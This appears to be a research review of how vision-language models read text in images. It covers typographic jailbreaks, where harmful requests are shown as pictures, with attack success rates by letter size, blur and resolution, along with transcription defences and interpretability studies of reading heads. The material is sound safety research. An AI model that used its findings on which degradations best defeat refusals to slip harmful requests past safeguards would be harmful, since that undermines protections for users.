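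Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models became stricter and others looser. The Instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the Thinking version became looser. InternVL3.5-8B showed the opposite pattern, becoming slightly stricter with reasoning on and looser with it off, so reasoning doesn't always make a model looser.

Studies of internal states also found that images shift these states in different directions in different models. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, even blank images moved the states for harmful requests towards those typical of safe ones. But *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found that in a small version of Gemma-3, both safe and unsafe images moved the states towards refusal. These results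 match how related models behaved in the blank-image study, where Clean LLaVA-1.5 became looser and Gemma-3-12B became stricter.

Training is one likely cause. The Mixed version of LLaVA-1.5, whose training included safety examples with images, became stricter by 0.48, while the Clean version became looser by 0.85. About two thirds of those safety examples pair an image with an unsafe request or show something harmful, and Ding and colleagues note that the answers given in the examples are mostly simple refusals. A model trained on them could learn to refuse because an image is present, which would also explain why Ding and colleagues' safety-tuned models refused safe instructions accompanied by a white square.

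## Tests of reading and reasoning on pictured text

When a model fails to refuse a harmful request shown in an image, the simplest explanation is that it reads pictured text badly. This explanation requires the model to read enough of the request to answer it but too little to recognise the harm, because a model that can't read the request at all can't carry it out.

### Letter size and attack success

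In *Reading Between the Pixels*, researchers at Cisco sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, both as typed text and as black letters on a white square. They used twelve letter sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels. The table gives attack success rates in percent for some of these sizes.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel letters | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
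| 8-pixel letters | 3.5 | 10.5 | 67.9 | 40.8 |
| 10-pixel letters | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| 20-pixel letters | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| 28-pixel letters | 5.7 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 46.0 |
| Typed prompt | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |

Attacks succeeded more often as the text became more legible, at least up to a text size of about 10 pixels. If harmful requests got through because the model read the text poorly, larger letters should have made the attacks less successful.

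The researchers also measured how close each picture was to its source text. They used two embedding models, JinaCLIP and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which turn a text or an image into a single vector and place matching texts and images near each other. Neither was one of the models under attack. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the distance between a picture's vector v and its text's vector t is:

- d = ‖v − t‖, which means that d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them

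Identical vectors have a distance of 0, and vectors at right angles have a distance of about 1.41. JinaCLIP's average distance fell from 1.265 for 6-pixel letters to 1.090 for 28-pixel letters. Across the twelve letter sizes, attacks tended to succeed more often when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the embedding model and the target.

These correlations are strong, but each rests on only twelve averages and depends mostly on the two smallest sizes. Recalculating the JinaCLIP correlations for the ten sizes from 10 pixels up gives about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL, −0.1 for Mistral and +0.2 for GPT-4o. For Claude it gives +0.8, mainly because attacks on Claude peaked at 10 pixels. Distance from the source text therefore seems to be a much better indicator of whether a model can read the picture than of what the model does after reading it.

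The same pattern appeared when the researchers kept the letters at 20 pixels and compared ten visual conditions, including the unaltered picture. Heavy blur cut the attack success rate from 18.0 to 0.7 percent on Claude and from 74.5 to 26.7 percent on Mistral. Turning the text on its side roughly halved the rate on both models but made little difference on GPT-4o. Adding visual noise moved the pictures slightly closer to the text, as measured by JinaCLIP, but did not make attacks more successful on any of the four models.

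Typed prompts also succeeded more often than pictured ones on every model, though only slightly on Qwen3-VL. The prompts already used tricks for defeating refusals, so this result doesn't show that pictures make harmful requests safer. Almost a quarter of the prompts contained odd strings of characters that an automated search had tuned to work as typed tokens. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4 percent of the time when typed and 4.9 percent when pictured, so showing them as images probably stopped the strings from working.

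### Unreadable text and refused text

Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tried to separate attacks that failed because the model couldn't read the request from attacks that failed because it refused. They took 50 prompts in each of five hard-to-read formats and changed the pictures faintly to bring their embeddings closer to that of the source text. They then sorted the models' responses from before and after the change.

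With 6-pixel letters, 35 of GPT-4o's 50 original responses were reading failures and 10 were refusals. After the change, 10 were reading failures, 28 were refusals, and one attack succeeded. The tiny letters had mostly hidden requests that GPT-4o would refuse once it could read them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less well protected. On heavily blurred text, its empty responses fell from 39 to 14 after the change, and successful attacks rose from none to 14.

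When the text was turned on its side, however, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19 and its empty responses from 13 to 8, while 11 attacks succeeded. Balakrishnan and Mendapara conclude that the same change to a picture can expose two weaknesses: a model may be safe only because it can't read the text, or it may refuse less when the picture changes slightly. In one format, the change raised Mistral's refusals from one to seven.

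The evidence for weaker refusal is the less secure of the two. The researchers chose prompts whose degraded pictures failed on both GPT-4o and Claude, so retrying the same pictures might have produced a few successes anyway. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help rule this out.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, put reading and refusal into one equation. For an image with an amount of distortion s, the chance that an attack succeeds is:

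- A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s)

An attack succeeds with probability I(1 − r)q, where I is the chance that the model understands the harmful intent, r is the chance that it then refuses, and q is the chance that an answer is actually harmful if the model doesn't refuse. Suppose q is 1. If a model understands every clear picture and refuses 95 percent of them, attacks succeed 5 percent of the time. If slight distortion lowers understanding to 90 percent and refusal to 50 percent, they succeed 45 percent of the time. If heavy distortion lowers understanding to 20 percent and refusal to 30 percent, they succeed only 14 percent of the time. Attack success can therefore peak at a moderate level of distortion, provided that refusal falls before understanding does.

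### Text that is hard to read but still readable

In *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, Song, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 770 harmful requests, each wrapped in a role-play story and shown as images at nine resolutions. At the lowest resolutions, the models could read almost nothing and the attacks failed. The success rate peaked at middling resolutions, where it was far higher than with typed text, and fell again at high resolutions. The table compares typed requests with images at the resolution where each model was most vulnerable. The last column gives the percentage of characters the model transcribed correctly at that resolution.

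| Model | Attack success, typed | Attack success, pictured | Characters transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 40.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 32.5 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5 | 57.5 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 31.4 | 67.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 36.7 | 86.2 | 95.4 |

Taking the worst of nine resolutions inflates the figures for pictured text somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a rise from 0 to 42.9 percent. The use of pictures alone also hardly explains the peak, since clear pictures were not especially dangerous. At high resolution, Qwen3-VL-235B answered 35.1 percent of requests, close to its rate for typed requests, and ByteDance's Doubao answered about 5 percent, below its typed rate of 17.3 percent.

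Low-resolution images also produce fewer visual tokens, so the researchers added blank space around the text until the token count matched that of the sharp images. Attacks still succeeded 69.4 percent of the time on Qwen3-VL. The role-play story mattered more. Without it, Qwen3-VL answered none of the typed requests, 3.1 percent of those in sharp images and 11.7 percent of those in degraded images. Poor image quality therefore weakened refusal of plain requests slightly and had a much larger effect when the requests were disguised.

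Song and colleagues call the cause cognitive overload, meaning that the effort of making out the letters leaves the model less attention for safety. This is best taken as a metaphor, because a network of this kind does the same number of calculations per token however blurred the letters are, and giving it more tokens did not help. The recoding explanation fits the results more simply, as it did for the flowcharts in ornate fonts.

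Zhou and colleagues report a similar pattern for images they cut into blocks and shuffled. GPT-4o-mini refused 84.1 percent of the unshuffled inputs and 73.5 percent of the mildly shuffled ones, while its accuracy at labelling the inputs as harmful barely changed, from 38.8 to 37.6 percent. But all the inputs were harmful, so an accuracy below 40 percent is weak evidence that the model understood them. GPT-5 labelled only 5.6 percent of the unshuffled inputs as harmful but refused 97.7 percent of them, so the labelling task evidently did not measure whatever made it refuse. Many of the images also showed scenes, so this is weaker evidence about pictured text.

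The Cisco study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 but found no comparable peak. The attack success rate on Claude was a few points higher at 10 pixels than at larger sizes, and moderate blur lowered it slightly. The two studies used different prompts and degraded the text in different ways, and testing only a few levels of blur could easily miss a peak in a narrow range. It is still unclear whether hard-to-read text weakens refusal in general or mainly when combined with a story like the one Song and colleagues used.

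### Shorter answers to pictured problems

A model that reads pictured text accurately may still not reason about it. Sun and colleagues compared seven models on seven benchmarks in five input modes. In the first three, they typed the whole prompt, showed all of it as an image, or showed the problem as an image and typed the instruction. In the other two, the model transcribed the image before solving the problem, either in a single response or in two passes, with its transcript given back as a new typed prompt for the second pass.

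The largest gaps appeared on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56 percent of the problems when they were typed and 30.71 percent when they were shown as images. Its responses averaged 617 characters for typed problems and 32 for pictured ones. One problem was to find how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour. The model worked out the remaining time and distance and correctly answered 6 when the problem was typed, but gave only the wrong answer 12 when it was pictured.

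The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent. In the third column, the picture also told the model to think step by step.

| Model | Typed | Pictured | Pictured, with prompt to reason | Transcribed in a separate pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 86.96 | 94.77 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 70.58 | 87.87 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.53 | 94.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 95.07 | 96.13 |
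| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 24.79 | 40.41 | 20.17 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 73.24 | 55.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83 | 96.51 | – | 68.16 |

Qwen3-VL-8B could clearly read the text in the pictures, because its accuracy recovered fully when it worked from its own transcripts. Prompting it to reason restored most of the accuracy without a transcript, which is good evidence that the model had been skipping steps. Having it transcribe and solve in a single response helped less, raising accuracy only to 56.94 percent.

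But shorter reasoning doesn't explain every gap. InternVL3-8B lost about 35 points on the pictured problems even though its answers were slightly longer, averaging 142 words compared with 131 on the typed problems. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the role of reasoning is not fully causal. They also found that calculation errors made up 16.7 percent of errors on pictured inputs and 11.1 percent on typed ones, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared errors within the same model and benchmark.

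A picture does not always shorten reasoning, either. Three of the seven models did about as well on pictured arithmetic problems as on typed ones. The wording around the picture could matter more than the picture itself. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.92 percent of the problems when the instruction was in the picture too, but only 4.47 percent when the instruction was typed and only the problem was pictured. The task explanation would predict this difference, since the problems were pictured in both cases but the instruction was not.

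Changing the typeface also moved accuracy by up to 38 points, with imitation handwriting lowering it the most. Yet when Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B transcribed samples of the handwriting, they got only 0.9 to 6.1 percent of the words wrong, and their transcription errors were not clearly linked to their wrong answers. The check covered only 50 items for each model and benchmark, so it could have missed the effect of a single misread number.

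### Real documents

Most of these pictures were artificial, with a few lines of black type on a white background. Models did better with images of real documents. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 answered 51.92 percent of the questions correctly from typed text and 77.25 percent from images of the pages. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.27 percent from text and 70.75 percent from images.

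Sun and colleagues suggest that printed pages resemble the documents that models see in training. This resemblance can't be the main reason for GPT-5.2's gain, because the model also scored 70.88 percent when the researchers rendered the same papers as plain images. Something about very long typed inputs may have hurt its performance. The look of the page did matter for InternVL3-8B, which scored 44.02 percent on typed papers, 44.64 percent on plain images and 54.43 percent on the original pages.

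On Wikipedia passages, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0 percent when the passage was typed, 95.5 percent when it was rendered as an image, and 84.5 percent on screenshots. The screenshots sometimes differed from the typed passages, which probably explains much of the drop. Finding a fact in a passage takes fewer steps than solving an arithmetic problem, so answering immediately reduces a model's accuracy less.

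### VISTA-Bench

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,500 questions about perception, reasoning and knowledge, each given once as typed text and once as an image of that text. Two thirds of the questions also include a photograph or diagram, which is the same in both versions. Nearly all of the models did worse on the pictured questions, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points, GPT-5.2 lost 11.7, and NEO-9B, a small open model, lost 31.0. Larger models did not always lose less, since the largest InternVL3.5 model lost 13.7 points and the small MiMo-VL-7B-RL lost only 0.3.

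The researchers attribute the gap between pictured and typed questions mainly to perception. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking scored 3.1 points lower on pictured questions overall, but 7.7 points lower with very small letters and 9.2 points lower with a brush-style font. With larger letters or standard fonts, the gap nearly disappeared, and the model sometimes did slightly better on pictured questions. In earlier tests on two other models, larger letters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

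To test whether reading was the problem, the researchers used separate tools to transcribe the pictured questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1 percent on typed questions, 52.3 percent on pictured ones and 56.0 percent on transcripts from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a modern text-reading tool. It scored only 33.2 percent on transcripts from the older program Tesseract, so a model can do much worse with a bad transcript than with the picture.

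Errors in the transcripts, or the loss of layout in formulas and code, are a more likely cause of the remaining 3.1-point gap than the one Liu, Feng and colleagues give. They take the gap as a sign that pictured and typed language are not equivalent inside the model, but the model received the transcripts as typed text.

VISTA-Bench's focus on perception is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding on reasoning, because the two groups tested different tasks. InternVL3.5-8B's score did not fall when arithmetic problems were shown as images, but it fell by 9.1 points in VISTA-Bench. Poor perception can lower a model's accuracy on dense or unusual text, while a habit of answering briefly can lower it on problems that need several steps.

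### Good readers that refuse less

If models fail to refuse pictured requests because they read them poorly, the models with the largest drops in accuracy on pictured questions should also have the largest drops in refusals on pictured requests. Five models appear in both VISTA-Bench and Li and colleagues' matched comparison. The table gives both drops in percentage points.

| Model | Drop in accuracy on pictured questions | Drop in refusals of pictured requests |
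|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.7 | 11.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 9.1 | 3.1 |

If anything, models that kept more of their accuracy on pictured questions had larger drops in refusals. GLM kept nearly all of its accuracy and had the largest drop. However, five models are too few to establish a trend, and answering exam questions is harder than reading a one-line request.

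*Safe in Its Own Words* tested MiMo-VL-7B-RL, which had almost no accuracy gap, on 100 requests from FigStep. The prompt included a warning that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. The model gave harmful answers to 2.0 percent of the typed requests and 21.0 percent of the pictured ones. FigStep's completion task may explain part of this difference, but poor reading is unlikely to.

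### Transcribing before deciding

If the comparison with human reading holds, transcribing the pictured text should restore refusal, ideally to the rate for the same request typed from the start. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this on five open models. In their method, the model first answers as usual and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it writes a caption of the image relevant to the user's question and answers again from the caption, without the image.

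On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised the share of harmless answers to images of written words by 42.2 percentage points, to 90.3 percent. For images that combined words with a generated picture, the share rose by 37.6 points, to 86.4 percent. The captions could repeat the harmful phrase from the image, giving it to the language model as typed text.

Both results were better than the 81.9 percent for typed versions of the questions, so transcription can't have been the only cause. The second prompt also told the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way. The image had been removed too, which may have restored many refusals in these older models whatever the caption contained. On another set of harmful questions, typed in full and paired with harmless images, four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20 percent of the time. Without the images, all five did so nearly 100 percent of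 the time.

Later methods also turn the image into text, but change which model does this and when. *DefenSee* (2025) has a separate model, GPT-4o, describe the image so that most of the later reasoning happens in text. Song and colleagues instead had the target model transcribe the image, judge whether the text was harmful and then respond, all in one answer. On degraded pictures, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from about 67 to 4 percent.

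The image was still present in that test, so the improvement did not require removing it. But the instructions also required a safety judgement and told the model to refuse harmful text, and either could have produced much of the improvement. The method caused no false refusals on 300 harmless document questions. These were ordinary documents, however, and the blank-image experiments showed that a stricter threshold mostly affects harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method also roughly doubled the length of the answers.

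Instructions of this kind were less effective in *Safe in Its Own Words*, which tested five safety instructions on two open reasoning models, again with 100 FigStep requests. One instruction told the model to transcribe the text, state what was being requested, and decide whether answering could cause harm. The lowest attack success rate with any of the five was 25.2 percent on LLaVA-CoT and 22.9 percent on R1-OneVision, so the transcription instruction did no better. Both models are weaker than Qwen3-VL and may have followed the instruction poorly. FigStep's completion task may also have kept prompting them to answer after they had transcribed the words.

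Transcribing the text within the same answer may help less than starting again with a typed prompt, as was true for arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 had also complied with some coded requests after writing out their hidden meaning. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to transcribe each request in a separate pass, submit the transcript with no image or added safety instruction, and compare the refusal rate with the rate for the original typed request. Gou and colleagues came closest to this, but they added a safety instruction, so the strong form of the prediction remains untested.

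### Does shorter reasoning weaken refusal?

Sun and colleagues measured shortened reasoning on tasks such as mathematics, science and general knowledge. None of their benchmarks tested refusal, so it is only an inference that pictures also weaken refusal by making models reason less.

The inference is plausible for requests whose harm becomes clear only after some thought, such as a disguised request or a flowchart, but less so for a plain request, since a refusal can be as short as any other answer. Models that reason at length are also vulnerable. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking had one of the highest attack success rates on degraded pictures, and in Li and colleagues' comparison, the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B refused fewer pictured requests than the ordinary version.

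*Safe in Its Own Words* contains a partial test. The researchers gave LLaVA-CoT a short explanation of why each FigStep request was harmful, to guide its reasoning. This made its reasoning safer but did not reliably make its final answers safer. A more direct test would compare how much a model reasons about the same harmful request when typed and when pictured, and check whether it answers the pictured requests it reasons about least.

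## Internal studies of how models read words in images

Researchers can study how a network reads words in images by disabling parts of it and checking which abilities it loses, much as psychologists learn from brain injuries. They can also check whether the network uses the same parts to process typed words.

### Labels that override pictures

Much of this work began with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of possible labels and picks the closest label.

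In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP, which they called multimodal neurons, that respond both to an object and to its written name. A written label can therefore override what the picture shows. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues found that adding misleading words to pictures of skin lesions cut the accuracy of a medical version of CLIP by up to 22 percentage points. These typographic attacks don't involve a harmful request, but they matter here because LLaVA and some other vision-language models use CLIP as their vision encoder.

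### Disabling the heads that carry words

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head gives every position a weight and draws most of its information from the positions with the highest weights. CLIP's encoder has one position for each patch of the image, plus one for the class token, which summarizes the whole image. CLIP compares only this summary with the labels.

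Hufe and colleagues first traced where in the network information about words reaches the class token. They wrote the wrong name on photographs of objects, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify either the object or the written word from the class token at each layer. Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word was low in the first half of the network, rose sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99 percent at the last layer.

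To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated a score for each head on each photograph:

- score = class token's attention to patches with text / its attention to all patches

If a head directs 30 percent of the class token's attention back to the class token, 50 percent to patches with text and 20 percent to other patches, its score is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. The researchers added up each head's scores and, starting with the highest total, blocked heads from passing information to the class token. They kept a change only if it improved accuracy on the mislabelled photographs. They ended the search when accuracy on ordinary photographs would have fallen by one percentage point, or when blocking ten heads in a row had not improved accuracy on the mislabelled ones.

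Disabling 29 of one model's 480 heads raised its score on the main test from 46.70 to 68.76 percent, the largest gain on that test, and lowered its score on ordinary photographs by only 0.66 points. In a separate test, the researchers left the heads on but shifted their attention away from the patches, which weakened the effect of the written label. Shifting the attention back strengthened the effect, so the heads help carry the words to the class token.

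The method is less impressive as a defence, because finding the text with a separate tool and blurring it raised the same model's accuracy to 79.56 percent.

Hufe and colleagues call the altered models dyslexic because, like people with an acquired dyslexia, they lose much of their reading ability but still recognise objects. The smallest model's accuracy at picking the right word from a short list fell from 55.5 to 25.0 percent. However, the dyslexias behind dual-route models affect some kinds of words more than others, and Hufe and colleagues did not compare kinds of words, such as real words and nonwords. The search for heads to alter also stopped before object recognition could suffer much, so the method guaranteed that this ability would largely survive. The main finding is that altering so few heads was enough to impair reading this much.

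Disabling the attention heads that process written words in the image encoder protects only the class token. LLaVA also passes patch tokens to its language model, so it might still read the words.

### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs photographs with known labels to choose which heads to disable. Liu, Ye and colleagues removed this requirement in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026). They broke each head's output into features and collected the images that activated each feature most strongly. These images look alike if the feature represents an object, such as a mallard, but may have nothing in common except writing if it represents text. Heads whose features each respond to very dissimilar images are therefore likely to represent text.

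The table gives average accuracy in percent for five versions of CLIP. In the last row, a head is disabled only when its output is unusually strong for a picture without text.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Objects with misleading sticky notes | Photographs with words edited in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Label-free | 80.5 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
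| Label-free, only when active | 81.4 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for one model on the sticky notes. On another small set of labelled objects, the label-free method did no better on average than Dyslexify. It also lowered the largest model's score on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points, although disabling heads only when they were active reduced the drop to 0.4 points.

The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing. Liu, Ye and colleagues also ranked heads by how much their features depended on patches with text. Replacing real words with scrambled letter shapes hardly changed the ranking in one model (a correlation of 0.98) and changed it somewhat more in another (0.79). This suggests the heads work at an early stage of reading, before the difference between words and nonwords matters. Disabling them may be more like stimulating the sites in the surgical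 study where stimulation stopped patients from reading any kind of word.

The method was much less effective on the vision encoders of full vision-language models. On questions about pictures with misleading words, it raised accuracy by about a point in Gemma-3. The improvement was somewhat clearer in Qwen3-VL, and there was no effect in InternVL3.5. In one comparison, disabling random heads from the same layers helped about as much as the method did, except on the hardest questions. Liu, Ye and colleagues did not measure how much reading ability any of the models lost.

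### Heads that read and heads that copy

The language model inside a vision-language model has its own attention heads. Some of them help copy typed text. If a long prompt contains the sentence "the passkey is 1234" and the model has to repeat the number, these heads attend most strongly to each digit as the model produces it. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, looked for heads that do the same for pictured text. They turned long passages into sets of 2 to 12 images and asked for a passkey or sentence hidden in them. A head scored a hit when the model produced a correct token while the head's strongest attention was on a patch that showed part of the answer:

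- score = hits / tokens in the answer

A head with hits on three of four digits would score 0.75. Baek and colleagues counted a head as a reading head if its score averaged more than 0.1 over 1,200 trials and exceeded 0.1 in at least 120 of them.

The researchers found nearly twice as many reading heads as copying heads. Reading heads usually followed most of an answer, while copying heads often responded to only part of one. Qwen2-VL-7B used many of the same heads for characters with similar shapes. The digit "1" and the letter "i" shared four of their top five heads, which suggests that the heads are still sensitive to visual form.

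Baek and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one set, which gave 0.347 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 for InternVL2-8B. The first figure is not especially low, since two sets of equal size with that overlap would share about half their heads.

Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues reported a much larger overlap in *From Retrieval to Recognition* (September 2026). They had models transcribe whole passages, tables and formulas, and identified copying heads separately with typed text. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 reading heads were also among the top 20 copying heads, depending on the material. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the overlap was 13 to 15. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one head.

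On Baek and colleagues' scale, 13 to 17 shared heads out of 20 corresponds to 0.48 to 0.74. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, at least for Qwen's models. The tasks may explain some of the remaining difference, since transcribing a page resembles copying more than finding a passkey in a set of images does.

Huangfu and colleagues also tested what information the shared heads carry. They made pairs of images that differed in one character. For one image in each pair, they kept the heads' attention fixed and replaced the information at that character's position with information from the other image. In all 184 pairs of ordinary text, this pushed the model towards the other image's character, though not far enough to change its answer. Substituting information from elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. The heads therefore pass on which character is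 at a given position, rather than only marking where the text is.

They then compared models before and after specialised transcription training. The models kept 17 to 20 of their top 20 reading heads for each kind of material, but the importance of individual heads changed. Even extensive training in reading images seems to adjust existing connections more than it builds a new path.

### Reading words and naming objects

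The heads that read words in images may also process pictures without words. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) placed random words on photographs and used the logit lens to find heads whose output favoured the correct word. When they disabled the top 10 percent of these heads, all four models they tested could no longer transcribe the words. When they redirected the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B from the word "bike" to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers" instead.

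Some of these reading heads may have developed from heads that first handled typed text. The language model behind Qwen3-VL-2B has 11 known filter heads, which pick out items in typed text that match a request. Six of them are among the top 10 percent of reading heads in the vision-language model, while about one would be expected by chance.

Feucht and colleagues combined the reading heads' weights into a single transformation and applied it to the vectors for image patches. This let them identify objects and written words from layer 0, where the image enters the language model. The result counts against the idea that a pictured word has no recognisable meaning until late in the network, although researchers may be able to extract information that the model does not yet use. Feucht and colleagues also made Qwen3-VL-8B describe a tractor as a revolver by altering its internal states. This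 shows that the model uses the information at some point. The experiment can't show when, because they made the change at every layer.

### Where pictured text becomes usable

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, tested when models use pictured text. They took 315 photographs containing text, such as signs, labels and screens, and made copies with the text painted out. At each layer, they subtracted the internal states for the copy from those for the original and found the main directions along which the states differed. For a state h and directions p₁ to pₙ, each of length 1, they then removed the text signal as follows:

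- h′ = h − Σ (h · pᵢ) pᵢ

Removing those directions leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If removing them at one layer makes the model much worse at reading text in new photographs, the model depends on them at that layer. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for up to 72.9 percent of the variation in the differences. As a check, Steinberg and Gal painted out areas without text, and removing the resulting directions had almost no effect on reading.

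Qwen3-VL-4B was most sensitive at layers 16 to 20 of 36, and Qwen3-VL-8B at layer 17 of 36. In Qwen3-VL-2B, sensitivity was spread over layers 8 to 15 of 28, with another peak at layers 25 and 26. Phi-4 was most sensitive at layers 3 to 9 of 32, and InternVL3.5-4B at layers 2 and 3 of 36.

Steinberg and Gal attribute this pattern to how image features enter the language model. Qwen3-VL adds them at several early layers, which might delay the use of text, while the other two models add them all at the start. Qwen3-VL-2B has the same design as the larger Qwen3-VL models but no single peak in the middle, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

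They also applied the directions from these photographs to images from OCRBench, which covers many styles of text, and InfoVQA, which consists of infographics. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and the depth of the layer that caused it, as a percentage of the network's depth.

| Model | Original photographs | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 (50%) | 30.8 (83%) | 22.0 (11%) |
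| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 (93%) | 20.0 (93%) | 72.0 (93%) |
| Phi-4 | 44.3 (25%) | 4.0 (3%) | 18.0 (31%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 (6%) | 69.0 (6%) | 29.0 (49%) |

The directions transferred to both sets, though only weakly for Phi-4 on OCRBench. The most sensitive layer transferred less well. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it moved from the middle of the network to near the end for OCRBench and near the beginning for InfoVQA. The claim that this model starts to use pictured text halfway through is therefore supported only for text in everyday photographs. Any comparison between these layers and those where refusal is decided should use the same kind of image for both measurements.

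Removing the text signal sometimes harmed other abilities. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions from layers 17 to 19 lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 2 points but raised accuracy on counting by 4.3 points, perhaps because text had been interfering with counting. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing one direction at layer 2 cut accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2 to 25.0 percent, so text and general vision seem closely entangled there.

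### Does damage to one path spare the other?

If the comparison with human reading holds, researchers should be able to impair a model's reading of pictured text without affecting its reading of typed text, and the reverse. Baek and colleagues came closest to showing both. They disabled 20 reading heads, 20 copying heads or 20 random heads and tested the models on images of documents (DocVQA) and on typed passages (Natural Questions and HotpotQA). The scores in the table measure, out of 100, how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones.

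| Model and test | Random heads disabled | Reading heads disabled | Copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, DocVQA | 75.1 | 59.7 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, Natural Questions | 57.3 | 56.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HotpotQA | 48.9 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, DocVQA | 38.3 | 24.2 | 38.2 |
| InternVL2-8B, Natural Questions | 57.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| InternVL2-8B, HotpotQA | 33.5 | 34.8 | 25.7 |

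In both models, disabling the reading heads hurt performance only on the document test. In InternVL2-8B, disabling the copying heads hurt performance on HotpotQA but not on the document test. Together these results form a double dissociation, although it did not appear on Natural Questions. In Qwen2-VL-7B, disabling the copying heads hurt performance on both kinds of text.

Huangfu and colleagues found less separation between copying heads and reading heads in Qwen2-VL-2B. Disabling the model's top 20 copying heads raised its error rate for transcribing images of ordinary text from 11 to 62 percent. Disabling the top 20 reading heads for those images cut its recall of typed text from 91 to 36 percent. When the model had to say whether an object was in a picture, disabling the overlapping heads did no more harm than disabling random heads, so the overlapping heads were not simply important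 for vision in general.

In Qwen3-VL-2B, disabling the top 20 reading heads for ordinary text raised the transcription error rate by about 40 points but left typed recall unchanged. Disabling 27 of these heads lowered typed recall only from 100 to 97 percent, but disabling the same number of reading heads for tables or formulas lowered it to 41 and 34 percent, respectively.

The prediction therefore holds only in part. Results from InternVL2-8B, and from ordinary text in Qwen3-VL-2B, are evidence of some separate mechanisms within the language model. Results from Qwen2-VL-2B, and from tables and formulas in Qwen3-VL-2B, are stronger evidence of shared mechanisms. Steinberg and Gal did not test typed text, so the directions they found could be specific to words in images or could represent typed words too.

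Even the double dissociation in InternVL2-8B may be partly due to differences between the tasks, since finding an entry in a document differs from combining facts across typed passages. A fairer test would give the model the same passages and questions both as typed text and as images.

The reading heads that help a model transcribe a request shown in an image may not be the ones that make it refuse. Baek, Huangfu and Feucht, each with colleagues, identified these heads while a model was writing out the words or about to do so, but a model that refuses a request usually has no need to write it out first.

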